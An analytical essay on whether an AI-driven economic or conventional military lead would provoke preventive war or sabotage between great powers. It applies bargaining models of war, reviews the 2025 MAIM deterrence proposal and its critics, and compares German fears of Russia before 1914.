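# Whether AI-driven economic and military dominance short of superintelligence would destabilize the balance of power

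## When a shift in power leads to war

The balance of power is the distribution of military and economic strength among states. In a stricter sense, a balance exists when no state is strong enough to impose its will on the rest. Artificial intelligence (AI) could upset the balance well before it reaches superintelligence, the point at which it is vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state with better AI might grow its economy faster than its rivals, year after year. It might automate its industry, so that its output of ships, drones and munitions no longer depended on how many workers it had. It might also build stronger conventional (non-nuclear) forces. A broad lead is a large advantage in any of these three areas.

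It matters whether a broad lead would make violence between great powers more likely, because one current proposal would have them deter each other from racing to superintelligence and compete in industry and arms instead. That arrangement is safer only if the loser of the industrial competition can tolerate losing.

Before nuclear weapons, one country's growth made its neighbours less safe. In his chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon points out that a state's ability to fend off invasion then depended on the size of its forces relative to an enemy's, and the size of its forces depended on its population and economy. Outside powers usually countered this danger by joining whichever side looked likely to lose, which discouraged states from starting wars. *Historical Trends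 on Preemption*, a survey of how international systems have kept the peace, adds that when a state outgrows the others by natural means, preserving the balance of power may itself be a reason to attack it.

### What "destabilizing" can mean

A state starts a preventive war because it expects to be weaker later, and that forecast may reach years ahead. Preemption, by contrast, is a response to an attack that leaders think is about to come, based on evidence such as troop movements or missile preparations.

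"Stability" has a narrower meaning in the nuclear literature than in ordinary speech. The Carnegie Endowment (2013) credits Edward Warner, who represented the US Secretary of Defense at the New START arms talks, with two widely used definitions. Crisis stability is the absence of incentives to use nuclear weapons first, and arms-race stability is the absence of incentives to build up a nuclear force. Both ideas also apply to other weapons. Crisis stability can fail without anyone intending it. CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland, warns that seemingly routine preparations for a possible war can interfere with the diplomacy meant to avert it, since armed forces value surprise and decisive early effects.

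A broad lead could therefore be destabilizing by bringing on a war, provoking sabotage short of war (such as a cyberattack on a data centre), or setting off an arms build-up. These need not happen together. Two nuclear powers that would never invade each other might still sabotage each other's factories and arm at ruinous expense. Fearon doubts that AI will undo nuclear deterrence, but accepts that if it weakened a state's ability to retaliate, the rush to restore that ability could itself be dangerous.

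### The promise a rising state cannot make

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) gives the standard explanation of why governments might fight over a forecast shift in power. If two governments roughly agree on each side's odds of winning, they could divide what they are disputing in line with those odds and both avoid the destruction of fighting. An explanation of war therefore has to show what blocks that deal, and one side's fear is not enough. Fearon found two obstacles convincing. The first is that governments have private knowledge of their own strength and resolve, along with reasons to bluff about it. The second is the commitment problem, in which governments cannot trust each other to keep a bargain.

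Preventive war, on this account, is a commitment problem. The rising state does not want to fight while it is still weak and would gladly promise to limit its later demands. But no court or police force can hold it to that promise, and once it has grown stronger it will have good reason to ask for more. The declining state can foresee this, so war can break out even if neither side is greedy or misinformed. Fearon adds that the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept later, and may attack even if it never expects the rising state to attack. His example is the 1991 war over Kuwait. If Iraq had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would not have invaded the United States, but it would have had great leverage over a country that relied on oil.

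The advantage of striking first can cause war in a similar way. Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers who would each rather live quietly than duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to. If a state wins with probability pf when it strikes first and only ps when it strikes second, no peaceful division holds once the gap between pf and ps exceeds the two sides' combined war costs, measured as a share of the stake. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that this too is a shift in power, because a state that holds its fire gives its enemy the chance to strike first and so becomes weaker. He traces both crisis instability and preventive war to a large and rapid shift in the distribution of power.

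### When the declining state fights

Powell's general condition yields a simple test. Suppose two states dispute something worth one unit in every period, such as influence over a region. The declining state would win a war now with probability p1, but from the next period on with a smaller probability p2. The winner of a war keeps the stake for good. Both sides value each period at δ times the one before, where δ is below 1, so keeping the stake for good is worth 1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ). War costs the declining state cD and the rising state cR, in units of one period's stake.

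If the declining state fights now, it can expect

p1/(1 − δ) − cD

If it waits, the riser can buy it off with the whole of this period's stake, worth 1. Later payments are the difficulty. From the next period on, the riser will never settle for less than it could get by fighting, which is (1 − p2)/(1 − δ) − cR. Its promises are credible only up to what remains of the total after that, namely p2/(1 − δ) + cR. The best peace on offer is therefore worth

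1 + δ[p2/(1 − δ) + cR]

The declining state fights when war is worth more than this. Multiplying through by (1 − δ) and collecting terms gives

**p1 − δ·p2 > (1 − δ)(1 + cD + δ·cR)**

The left side is roughly the size of the drop. The right side is the sum of two things that make war less likely, the stake that the rising power can give away at once and the destruction that both powers avoid by not fighting.

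Let δ be 0.9, which makes permanent possession worth 10. Consider a state whose chance of winning is about to fall from 0.5 to 0.2, with war costing each side 1. The left side is 0.5 − 0.18 = 0.32 and the right side is 0.1 × (1 + 1 + 0.9) = 0.29, so the state fights. War is worth 4 to it, and the best credible peace is worth 3.7. If war cost each side 1.2 instead, the state would not fight.

With the same costs but a fall only to 0.45, the left side shrinks to 0.095 while the right side stays at 0.29, so the state prefers peace by a wide margin. The speed of the decline matters as much as its size. If the state loses the same 0.3 as before, but in six steps of 0.05, the left side never rises above 0.095. A state that would have fought over the sudden fall therefore accepts the gradual one, although it ends up just as weak.

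Now restore the large, sudden fall and set the costs at 10 each, as a stand-in for nuclear war. Each side would lose as much as the stake is worth for all time. The left side is still 0.32, but the right side is 2.0, and there is peace. War is worth minus 5 to the declining state, which would do better to hand over everything. (At costs this high the formula credits the declining state with a peace worth 11.8 out of a total of 10, because the riser too would sooner give up the stake than fight. The verdict does not depend on that excess.)

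The test is lenient in one respect, because it assumes that the rising state offers all it credibly can. In Fearon's model, the rising state makes every demand and concedes only enough to prevent a war. Rewritten in terms of the declining state's chances, his condition for war is p1 − δ·p2 > (1 − δ)[1 + (1 − δ)cD]. With costs of 1, the threshold drops from 0.29 to 0.11. The sudden fall to 0.2 still brings war and the fall to 0.45 still does not, but war breaks out over a much wider range of costs. The state facing the sudden fall fights a hard-bargaining rival whenever war would cost it less than 4, but stops fighting a generous one at about 1.2. Between those costs, whether war breaks out depends on how the rising state bargains, while at a cost of 10 its bargaining makes little difference.

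The nuclear example does not rule out preventive wars by nuclear-armed states, though, because leaders weigh the destruction a war would bring against what is at stake. If they believe that their regime's or country's survival is in play, the same destruction weighs less in comparison. Fearon's 2025 chapter compares pre-nuclear conflict to a wrestling match, which the stronger side wins, and nuclear conflict to an auction in which states bid by running a risk of escalation. A weaker state that cares more about the outcome can outbid a stronger one. The chapter concludes that even massive AI-driven growth would give a state no safe way to seize large amounts of territory from a nuclear-armed rival, which is on the whole reassuring about the effects of a broad lead. Whether AI could find and destroy the rival's nuclear weapons is a separate and more technical question.

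The nuclear example also does not cover sabotage. The cost of 10 that rules out invasion may not apply to a cyberattack, because sabotage harms the attacker far less than war does, particularly when the victim cannot tell who did it. Sabotage only has to slow the shift in power to be worthwhile.

### Who is declining, and how often it matters

The inequality applies to the leader in AI as well as to the states behind it, because a leader that expects others to copy its technology expects to lose ground. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, examined three scenarios involving artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can match or exceed human performance across a broad spectrum of tasks. They judged the probability of war low in absolute terms, but found that a state would be more likely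 to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one.

Their framework resembles the inequality, with one addition. Clark (2025) reports in *Import AI 430* that it depends on the nature of the expected shift, the effectiveness of preventive measures, their cost, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable anyway. Clark infers that a slow spread of AI into economies and armed forces would lower the risk, because states that are behind would feel they had time to catch up. That seems right for those states, but a state trying to keep a monopoly might attack because it expects others to catch up. The effect of slow diffusion therefore depends on whether the fears of the leading state or of its followers are driving events.

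The historical evidence is mixed on how often shifts in power lead to war. Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's verdict that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Yet Fearon himself thinks the preventive motive is seldom enough to cause a war alone, and more often makes leaders more willing to take risks in a dispute that has other causes. Economic shifts may be even less likely to lead to war, since Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, call large and rapid ones exceedingly rare. Ordinary growth is too slow to produce them. A country growing at 10 per cent a year beside a rival growing at 2 per cent needs about nine years to double its relative size. For AI to produce a broad lead quickly, it would have to raise growth well above these rates or increase military power more directly.

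Jack Levy, a political scientist who studies preventive war, argues that even a limited shift in power, well short of one state overtaking another, can trigger military action. He argues this is most likely when the shift crosses an important threshold of military power, and his clearest example is a state acquiring nuclear weapons. By this reasoning, a modest improvement in conventional forces that suddenly put a rival's vital defences at risk could matter more than a decade of faster economic growth.

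Powell describes another path to war that requires no shift in power. If deterring an enemy indefinitely costs more than fighting one war to remove the threat, a state may prefer the war. President Dwight Eisenhower weighed something like this in 1953, before the Soviet Union had a large nuclear force. He wrote to his secretary of state that the expense of permanent readiness "would either drive us to war" or lead to some form of dictatorial government. He did not start that war, and the Soviet arsenal soon made the option far less attractive. Still, the episode is a reason to doubt that a military build-up is a harmless alternative to fighting.

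### Power transition theory

Older work reaches partly different conclusions. In *World Politics* (1958), the political scientist A. F. K. Organski argued that industrialization changes the ranking of states faster than the international order can adjust. In his theory, a dominant power and its satisfied friends keep the peace as long as they are clearly ahead, and the danger comes when a dissatisfied challenger catches up. Robert Gilpin, in *War and Change in World Politics* (1981), focused on the order itself. Territory, trading rules and prestige reflect how strong states were when they settled those matters. As states grow at different rates, a gap opens between what a state has and what it is now strong enough to win. Great wars have usually closed this gap, and Gilpin thought the declining leader might well start them.

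Organski's version and the commitment problem have different implications for a broad lead. For Organski, parity is the dangerous condition, so a dominant and satisfied state that used AI to pull further ahead would make the world safer, while a challenger that used it to catch up would make it more dangerous. In the bargaining model, parity is not especially dangerous. With δ at 0.9 and costs of 1, a sudden drop from 0.9 to 0.6 gives 0.36 on the left side of the inequality, and a drop from 0.4 to 0.1 gives 0.31. Both exceed 0.29, so a weak state about to become hopelessly weak has nearly as much reason to fight as a strong one about to lose its margin. Power transition theory also includes satisfaction, which the model leaves out. A state content with the existing order may make no new demands as it grows, and its neighbours may know this.

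### What the model leaves out

The inequality assumes that each state acts as a single decision-maker. Powell himself shows that a ruling faction may choose war if winning would improve its chance of staying in power, even when a settlement would leave the country as a whole better off. AI also makes the assumption less realistic, since private companies run the leading American projects and their decisions can shift the balance of power without any government choosing to do so.

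The model also assumes that both sides foresee the shift and agree on its size, which they may not do with AI. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy expects China to follow American AI development closely, but observes that influential people in China appear more likely than those in the United States to doubt that today's language models will scale to superintelligence. A government that does not expect a shift has no reason to prevent it. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, stresses that stability depends on what decision-makers believe about the technology, so a government could also attack because it fears an advantage its rival does not have.

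The model also leaves out accidents, false alarms and unauthorized attacks. Even if none of these happened, it could not predict particular wars. In *War Is in the Error Term*, Erik Gartzke argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why one crisis ended in fighting and another did not is like explaining why a coin came up heads.

*The Armed Peace* (Leventoğlu and Slantchev 2007) raises a deeper objection, that the usual account never specifies how fighting solves the commitment problem. The inequality above avoids the difficulty by assuming that the winner keeps the stake for good. Real victories are seldom so final. This matters a good deal for AI, because bombing a data centre or a robot factory destroys equipment but leaves most of the knowledge of how to build another. If an attack only delays the rival by a few years, the declining state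 gains less than p1/(1 − δ) from it and should be correspondingly less willing to attack.

Assessing an actual rivalry therefore means asking how large the shift in power is, how fast it is coming, what the states would lose by war and, separately, by sabotage, and whether the rising state can reassure its rivals. Fearon notes that a rising state may gain by limiting its own new strength or giving some of it away. He interprets the old European practice of compensation this way, in which a power that won territory was expected to let its rivals make matching gains. Provinces suited that purpose because a government could hand them over and everyone could see that it had. The equivalent for a lead in AI is much less clear, because a state might share its software and still keep the chips, factories and engineers that put it ahead.

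## The 2025 proposal to move rivalry into industry and arms

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose that great powers deter one another from racing to superintelligence and compete in industry and arms instead. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organization. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang at the time ran Scale AI, a company that prepares data for training AI systems. They favour accepting a multipolar world, in which several powers have advanced AI and hold each other in check, rather than leaving AI developers alone, joining a moratorium or seeking a monopoly on superintelligence. They warn in particular against an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence, because rivals would easily find its data centres and sabotage them.

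### Deterrence, nonproliferation and competitiveness

The deterrent part of the strategy concerns a state's attempt to build superintelligence first and gain lasting control over its rivals. Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to attack such a project because the state might lose control of its AI, which would threaten everyone, or keep control and be able to dominate them. Saboteurs could begin by secretly degrading a training run, the long computation that produces a model, and could go as far as destroying data centres. If every government expects this response, none should make the attempt. Hendrycks and colleagues call this arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

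MAIM only loosely resembles nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas sabotage under MAIM would stop a project before it did any harm. In their reply to critics, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) compare such sabotage with American action against Iran's nuclear programme. They call it preemption, but much of it would be preventive in the usual sense, since an unfinished AI project is not an imminent attack.

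Nonproliferation is mainly meant to stop terrorists from using AI to make weapons. Governments would track high-end AI chips and protect model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, from theft. AI companies would block requests for help with weapons. Great powers can agree on most of this, since none of them would gain from terrorists releasing an engineered plague.

The proposal's recommendations on competitiveness are the ones that matter for a broad economic and military lead. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to manufacture advanced chips at home, in part because supplies from Taiwan are at risk. As AI takes over more work, a country's output comes to depend on how much computing power it has as well as how many people. They also want governments to secure their supply of drones and bring AI into weapons and military command.

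The idea of channelling rivalry appears in section 5.2 and the conclusion. The conclusion likens strategic competition to containment, the Cold War policy of holding the Soviet Union in check without fighting it. The great powers would direct their energies into becoming stronger and more resilient, for example by making chips domestically. The goal of resilience is easier to accept, because a country with its own chip plants has less reason to fight over someone else's. The goal of strength is harder to accept, because a great power's military strength matters only relative to its rivals', so one side's gain is the other's loss.

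The proposal's summary chart lists competitiveness as the response to a shifting basis of economic power, and deterrence as the response to superweapons. This is the clearest sign that the proposal treats an economic lead as something for rivals to match, not sabotage. The strategy therefore depends on being able to tell the two problems apart.

### Subnuclear dominance and strategic monopoly

The proposal divides superweapons into two tiers by their effect on nuclear deterrence. Subnuclear dominance is an advantage that lets a state subdue its rivals while their nuclear deterrent still works. The examples are cyberweapons that could wreck a country's infrastructure, devices that disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, and next-generation drones. A strategic monopoly is an advantage that also cancels the deterrent. It would take something like a missile defence that could stop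 a retaliatory strike. Hendrycks and Khoja include advanced antimissile technology among the weapons a superintelligence might produce.

The bargaining model from the previous section gives some support to drawing the line there. Assume, as before, that permanent possession of the stake is worth 10 and nuclear war costs each side 10, but that the declining state would have no chance of winning a later war. If its deterrent survives, a later war would still cost the rising state 10, so the best peace the rising state can credibly offer is worth 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, the whole stake. If the deterrent is gone and a later war would cost the rising state nothing, the best credible peace is worth 1, the stake for a single period. A strategic monopoly therefore destroys the value of the rising state's promises, which subnuclear dominance need not do. However, these figures are the most the rising state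 could credibly offer, and if it bargained hard it might concede far less, even to a nuclear power.

It is less clear which policy applies to subnuclear dominance. Drones are among the superweapons, which the chart assigns to deterrence, but Hendrycks and colleagues also urge governments to compete in drones. A state that followed this advice successfully enough could gain the kind of advantage that deterrence is meant to prevent.

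If rivals should deter every superweapon, military competition is safe only while no state gets far ahead, and a government building excellent drones has to guess when its rivals will start attacking the factories. If they should deter only a strategic monopoly, a state may arm until it can subdue a rival by conventional means, and the strategy relies on the rival tolerating this. Some of the wording favours the second reading, since the conclusion describes MAIM as the answer to a state that seeks a monopoly on power.

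A third reading comes from the reply to critics, in which Hendrycks and Khoja name "intelligence recursion" as an activity worth deterring. They mean fully autonomous AI research and development, with AI systems designing their own successors. They think a state that achieved it could go from a small lead to superintelligence, most likely over months or years. This reading ties sabotage to a method of AI research rather than to the weapons it might produce. It is the most workable of the three, because a government would know whether it was running such a project. On this reading, though, MAIM would not cover the case at issue, because a country could gain subnuclear dominance with ordinary AI, large factories and a competent army, without ever attempting a recursion.

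Other writers do not always keep the tiers apart. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, Jason Ross Arnold counts cyberweapons, electromagnetic pulses, drones and economic dominance towards strategic monopoly. If a careful critic can merge the tiers, a defence ministry working from incomplete intelligence may do so too.

### The missing threshold

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that states may make "destabilizing bids for economic and military dominance" and predict that superpowers "will not accept a large disadvantage in AI capabilities". Both statements seem to apply well beyond superintelligence, but Hendrycks and colleagues never specify how large an economic or conventional military lead a rival would find intolerable.

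AI capabilities are hard to separate in practice from what a country does with them, because the same chips and data centres serve research, industry and the armed forces. This weakens one possible defence of the proposal, that a state must stay near the frontier in AI itself but may fall behind in output or drones without feeling that its survival is in question. The paper's discussion of chip manufacture also connects an advantage in chips with a "unipolar force", which seems at odds with the strategy's aim of a multipolar world.

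Hendrycks and Khoja come closest to a direct answer when they write that many traditional military asymmetries are "costly but bearable", while sole access to superintelligence would probably let a state dominate its rivals completely. This position is reasonable and fits what the bargaining model implies about gradual decline and the destructiveness of nuclear war. But they make this contrast in passing and do not defend it with cases. Their claim is also about traditional asymmetries, which would not include a rival using AI to double its industrial output in a few years.

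They then weaken the contrast by arguing that how quickly a state can develop and field new weapons matters more than any particular weapon. If so, a rival facing a subnuclear advantage will also consider what the next advantage might be. It may tolerate today's superior drones but not the laboratories and factories that produced them, since those could also be working on missile defence.

*Refining MAIM*, a critique from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), treats a clearly communicated red line as a requirement for effective deterrence and finds that MAIM in its current form does not meet the necessary conditions. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that an ambiguous threshold can also deter. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without specifying how destructive it would have to be,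 and no rival has taken down the American power grid. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a red line can be too vague to work, and give "AGI" as an example.

The power grid analogy works well for an intelligence recursion but poorly for a broad lead. A government knows whether it is attacking a power grid and can choose not to, but no single decision produces economic growth. Thousands of firms contribute to it for ordinary commercial reasons, and a government that wanted to stay below an unstated limit would have to guess where the limit was and hold back its own economy to match. "A large disadvantage" is about as vague as "AGI", so by the paper's own standard, a rival could not learn from it what to avoid.

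### How the authors expect the standoff to end

To limit competition, Hendrycks and colleagues propose confidence-building measures for drones and a requirement that a human approve attacks that could escalate a conflict. In arms control, confidence-building measures usually include steps such as exchanging information or giving notice of exercises, so that governments do not misread each other. Both proposals are sensible precautions against accidental war and crises that move faster than leaders can think. They do less to stop preventive war, which can start without any misunderstanding.

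Other measures apply to the AI projects themselves. Rivals would agree on an escalation ladder, an understood sequence of responses from mild to severe, and build data centres far from cities so that an attack on one would kill fewer people. They would also allow some inspection of their projects, perhaps by an AI system that examined a rival's code and reported only whether it complied with an agreement, which would protect commercial and military secrets. This could show that a data centre was not being used for a recursion, but it would not reassure rivals about one that was openly running robot factories.

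The conclusion describes a hoped-for outcome in which AI spreads through the economy and makes countries richer. Leaders see more to gain from trade with one another, and relations between the great powers relax. In that calmer period, the powers jointly begin a slow intelligence recursion under multilateral supervision, with little tolerance for risk and negotiated sharing of the benefits. The industrial competition is thus a stage on the way to a settlement, and Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM has to hold only for some years, until states can move to a deterrence regime they can verify more reliably.

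The case is stronger than the strategy's slogans suggest. If the competitive period is short and growth stays near historical rates, no country will pull very far ahead before the settlement, and a government that expects to share in the later gains has a reason to tolerate a temporary lag. The weak point is the order of events. Benefit-sharing resembles the old European practice of compensation, except that the followers would have to accept the widening gap first and trust the leader to negotiate their share afterwards, when it had less need to. This is a milder form of the same commitment problem. The hoped-for relaxation also assumes that AI enriches the major powers at roughly similar rates, which is in doubt.

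Russia is the hardest case for the proposal. Hendrycks and Khoja acknowledge that a country with a weak AI industry might prefer outright preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. They are writing about superintelligence, but such a country would also have little hope in a contest over chips and automated industry, so moving the rivalry there would not help it.

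### The RAND commentary

About a week after the paper came out, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) of the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, published the best-known criticism of it, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. They objected that the threat to sabotage was itself coercive, that governments might attack too early on poor intelligence, and that the threat might not deter at all. They reasoned that a state loses essentially as much by halting its AI development as by having it sabotaged, so it may as well keep going.

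This objection shows how much the strategy depends on permitting competition. If a state had to choose between superintelligence and no advanced AI, the RAND argument would be close to decisive. But Hendrycks and Khoja would direct the threat at especially dangerous methods and steer states towards safer ones. A state that gave up a recursion could keep its data centres, commercial AI and military applications. This would strengthen deterrence, because the state would still have something to lose. If rivals began to sabotage a broad lead as well, a state could no longer protect its AI industry by staying away from superintelligence, and it would have less reason to do so.

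Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, later restated the criticism and added to it. He argues that the threat is not credible, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, and that there is no obvious point at which to carry it out. Each side would watch the other with near-paranoid intensity, and the result might be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that data centres are large, hot and hard to bury, that security at most AI companies is lax, and that much of the supposed danger of MAIM comes from racing to superintelligence. The last reply is fair for a superintelligence race but less helpful for a broad lead, where suspicion would fall on activities that the strategy encourages, such as building large data centres, which look much the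 same from outside whether their owners plan to automate warehouses or AI research.

Mazarr also objects that Hendrycks and colleagues predict disruptive military capabilities and a transformed economic competition without explaining precisely how these would upset the balance of power, apart from claiming that AI favours the attacker. He expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, unevenly across fields, with many of its advantages taking years to get through testing and manufacture. On this view, no single moment would offer one side absolute control.

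If he is right, power would shift gradually, but rivals might still feel unsafe. Mazarr says that perceptions will matter at least as much as reality, and his alternative, Resilient Equilibrium, includes heavy investment to avoid falling "decisively behind". He would also have each side formally promise not to attack the other's AI and show visible restraint in using new capabilities. The promises address the threat of sabotage more directly than anything in MAIM. Like Hendrycks and colleagues, however, he does not specify how large a gap would be decisive.

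*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), another RAND publication, proposes deterring conflict by making the American AI industry better able to survive attack. It also proposes countering the military capabilities that rivals gain from AI. Hendrycks and Khoja advise against hardening AI development in ways that rivals could take as a drastic escalation. Each recommendation makes sense separately, but the more an economy runs on AI, the more reason its government has to protect the data centres, and under MAIM that protection is a warning sign. Success in the permitted competition would therefore make the deterrent harder to maintain.

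### Delaney's review

In December 2025 Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), reviewed the debate in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. He published it on his Substack and IAPS republished it, but the views are his alone. He reduced the argument to three claims, each conditional on those before it: China expects near-total disempowerment if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70 per cent likely), China sabotages American AI badly enough to delay it by at least six months (about 60 per cent), and the United States backs down rather than risk a world war (about 60 per cent). By his estimates, the probability that all three hold is roughly 25 per cent. He treats the United States as the leader for simplicity and notes that the roles could be reversed.

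These are one analyst's judgments about superintelligence, but they also bear on a broad lead because of how Delaney defines disempowerment. He would count China as disempowered if the Communist Party fell from power or if the country ceased to be a great power. The second could happen without superintelligence or an invasion if another country outgrew China by a wide enough margin. Delaney also stresses that supremacy depends on the gap in capabilities, and that there is no discrete threshold at which superintelligence brings it. He describes a path on which a large enough lead in AI builds into economic, then industrial, and eventually military advantage. On this view, a broad lead may be an earlier stage of the same process as a bid for superintelligence.

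That continuity would allow what Delaney calls salami-slicing. The leader could add computing capacity and enlarge its training runs little by little, so that its rival never had a clear occasion to act. The rival may then do nothing, or it may act early because it expects no better occasion later. One commenter on Delaney's review argued that China's habit of seeking strategic parity would probably be enough to make it steal from or weaken American AI projects, even if it did not believe that decisive dominance was possible. But the commenter doubted that China would launch direct strikes unless it feared suddenly losing its sovereignty.

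Delaney also collects some of the best arguments for restraint on both sides. AI infrastructure is so closely tied to economic and military power that an attack on it might look more aggressive than the attacker intended, which gives a rival reason to hold back. The leader has reasons too, even if it is sure of winning. Subduing its rival might divert resources from its own rapid growth and forfeit the gains from trade, and any surviving nuclear weapons would put its cities at risk. The argument is stronger for a broad lead than for superintelligence, because a broad lead leaves those nuclear weapons in place.

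Delaney suggests that the leading state could bind itself by writing into the specifications of its AI systems that they must not help overthrow foreign governments and must block attempts to build a successor without this safeguard. If a rival could verify this rule, the commitment would be more credible than a rising state's promises ordinarily are, because the state would need its own AI systems to help it break the rule. Delaney doubts that the United States would accept such a strict limit. The rule would also do little to prevent more ordinary uses of a broad lead, such as extracting trade concessions or pressing a territorial claim.

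## Industrial overtaking before 1914

Two power shifts in the decades before 1914 provide a first test of Hendrycks and Khoja's claim that great powers can tolerate most traditional military asymmetries. Germany feared Russia's growth and went to war, though historians still debate how much that fear contributed to the decision. Over the same years, the United States overtook Britain without the two going to war. Nuclear weapons did not yet exist, so fear of annihilation cannot explain the Anglo-American peace.

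The table's figures for total output are estimates by the economic historian Angus Maddison, in billions of 1990 dollars adjusted for price differences. The shares of world manufacturing are Paul Bairoch's estimates, and the population and military figures come from Paul Kennedy's *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* (1987).

| | Germany | Russia | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
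| Output, 1870 | 72 | 84 | 100 | 98 |
| Output, 1900 | 162 | 154 | 185 | 312 |
| Output, 1913 | 237 | 232 | 225 | 517 |
| Share of world manufacturing, 1880 | 8.5% | 7.6% | 22.9% | 14.7% |
| Share of world manufacturing, 1900 | 13.2% | 8.8% | 18.5% | 23.6% |
| Share of world manufacturing, 1913 | 14.8% | 8.2% | 13.6% | 32.0% |
| Population, 1913 (millions) | 67 | 175 | 46 | 97 |
| Soldiers and sailors, 1914 (thousands) | 891 | 1,352 | 532 | 164 |

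Judged by output alone, Britain had far more to fear from America than Germany had from Russia. The American economy was about the size of the British one in 1870 and 2.3 times as large in 1913. Russian output rose only from 95 per cent of Germany's in 1900 to 98 per cent in 1913, and Russia's share of world manufacturing fell while Germany's rose. Germany made 17.6 million tons of steel in 1913 and Russia 4.8 million. At the average growth rates of 1900 to 1913, Russia would have needed more than two centuries to double its size relative to Germany. Anyone who blames the war on Russian growth therefore has to explain why such a small economic shift seemed so large to German leaders.

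### Russian soldiers and Russian railways

Part of the explanation is that Russia was recovering from a collapse. Defeat by Japan in 1905 and the unrest that followed had left its army unable to threaten central Europe, and Stevenson (2016), in *Land armaments in Europe, 1866-1914*, describes Germany and Austria-Hungary as unusually secure in those years. After 1909 a run of good harvests raised the Russian government's revenue, and it spent much of the money on rearmament. A reorganization in 1910 let the army mobilize faster. The same reform pulled troops back from the tip of Russian Poland, and that year's deployment plan was defensive, but planners in Berlin and Vienna paid attention to the faster mobilization.

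Russia adopted a much more aggressive war plan in 1912. In December 1913 it agreed with France on a railway programme, backed by French loans, that would allow it to move its mobilized divisions to the front up to 30 per cent faster by 1917–18. Russia was some forty times the size of Germany but had only about 70,000 kilometres of railway to Germany's 63,000, so new lines near the frontier made a great difference. On 7 July 1914 the Russian legislature gave final approval to the Great Programme, a four-year expansion that would add nearly half a million men to a peacetime army already much larger than Germany's.

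The speed of Russian trains mattered so much because of Germany's war plan. The General Staff intended to send most of the army through Belgium into France, win there in about six weeks, and turn east before Russia had fully assembled its forces. Faster Russian trains could ruin that plan even if Russia remained poorer and less industrial than Germany. Levy's argument about thresholds fits this case well, since a modest improvement in one capability threatened the plan on which Germany's defence depended.

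Germany was rich enough to respond. Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the General Staff, asked the Kaiser to conscript every German fit for service, according to *The First World War and the End of the Habsburg Monarchy*. The obstacle was the imperial budget, which the naval race with Britain and then the expansion of the army had pushed into deficit. The government paid for its 1913 army law with a one-off wealth tax that needed Socialist votes. Stevenson judges that Germany and Austria-Hungary would have found it extremely difficult to finance further rounds of the arms race, more so than Russia, France and Britain. Germany was therefore losing ground militarily while its industry pulled ahead of Russia's.

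German planners could predict when their military position would worsen. The French army was temporarily weaker in 1914 because a reform had just brought in two new age groups of conscripts at once. That reform would make it stronger by 1916, and Russia's railways and Great Programme would take effect by 1917–18. Germany had no means short of war, such as a cyberattack on the railways, to slow this buildup. The diplomatic alternative to war was to split Russia from France.

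### The evidence for a preventive motive

On 8 December 1912, during a crisis over the Balkans, Kaiser Wilhelm II summoned Moltke and the heads of the navy to his palace. The chancellor was not there. According to Admiral Georg von Müller's diary account in *The "War Council" (December 1912)*, Moltke called war inevitable and said "the sooner, the better". Alfred von Tirpitz, who was in charge of building the fleet, said the navy would prefer to wait a year and a half. Moltke replied that the navy would not be ready even then, while the army's position would keep getting worse because Germany's opponents could afford to arm faster.

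The chapter *Dress rehearsal in December* observes that few documents on imperial Germany have given historians so much trouble. Müller did not think Germany had set a date at the meeting, though that reading is tempting because June 1914 came a year and a half after that Sunday. He wrote that the meeting had almost no results, and that Moltke had not gone on to propose an ultimatum that would provoke Russia or France into war.

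The events around the meeting are at least as informative as the diary. According to *Beginning the Great War* (Röhl 2014), Germany had already decided to support Austria-Hungary if it found itself at war with Russia over Serbia, but the threat of British intervention stopped Germany at the last minute. On 11 December the loss of German support dissuaded Austria-Hungary from attacking Serbia. Moltke's forecast had not changed in the three days since the meeting, but the expected toll of war had risen, which was enough to prevent the attack.

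In the spring of 1914, Moltke again urged the foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, to support a preventive war while Germany still had "a reasonable chance". *The Illusion of Limited War* (Jarausch, 2012) reports this from Jagow's own account. Jagow was unwilling, but by 18 July he was making much the same argument to the German ambassador in London, writing that Russia would be ready to strike in a few years and would then crush Germany by weight of numbers. He added that he did not want a preventive war, but that Germany must not shirk the fight if it came.

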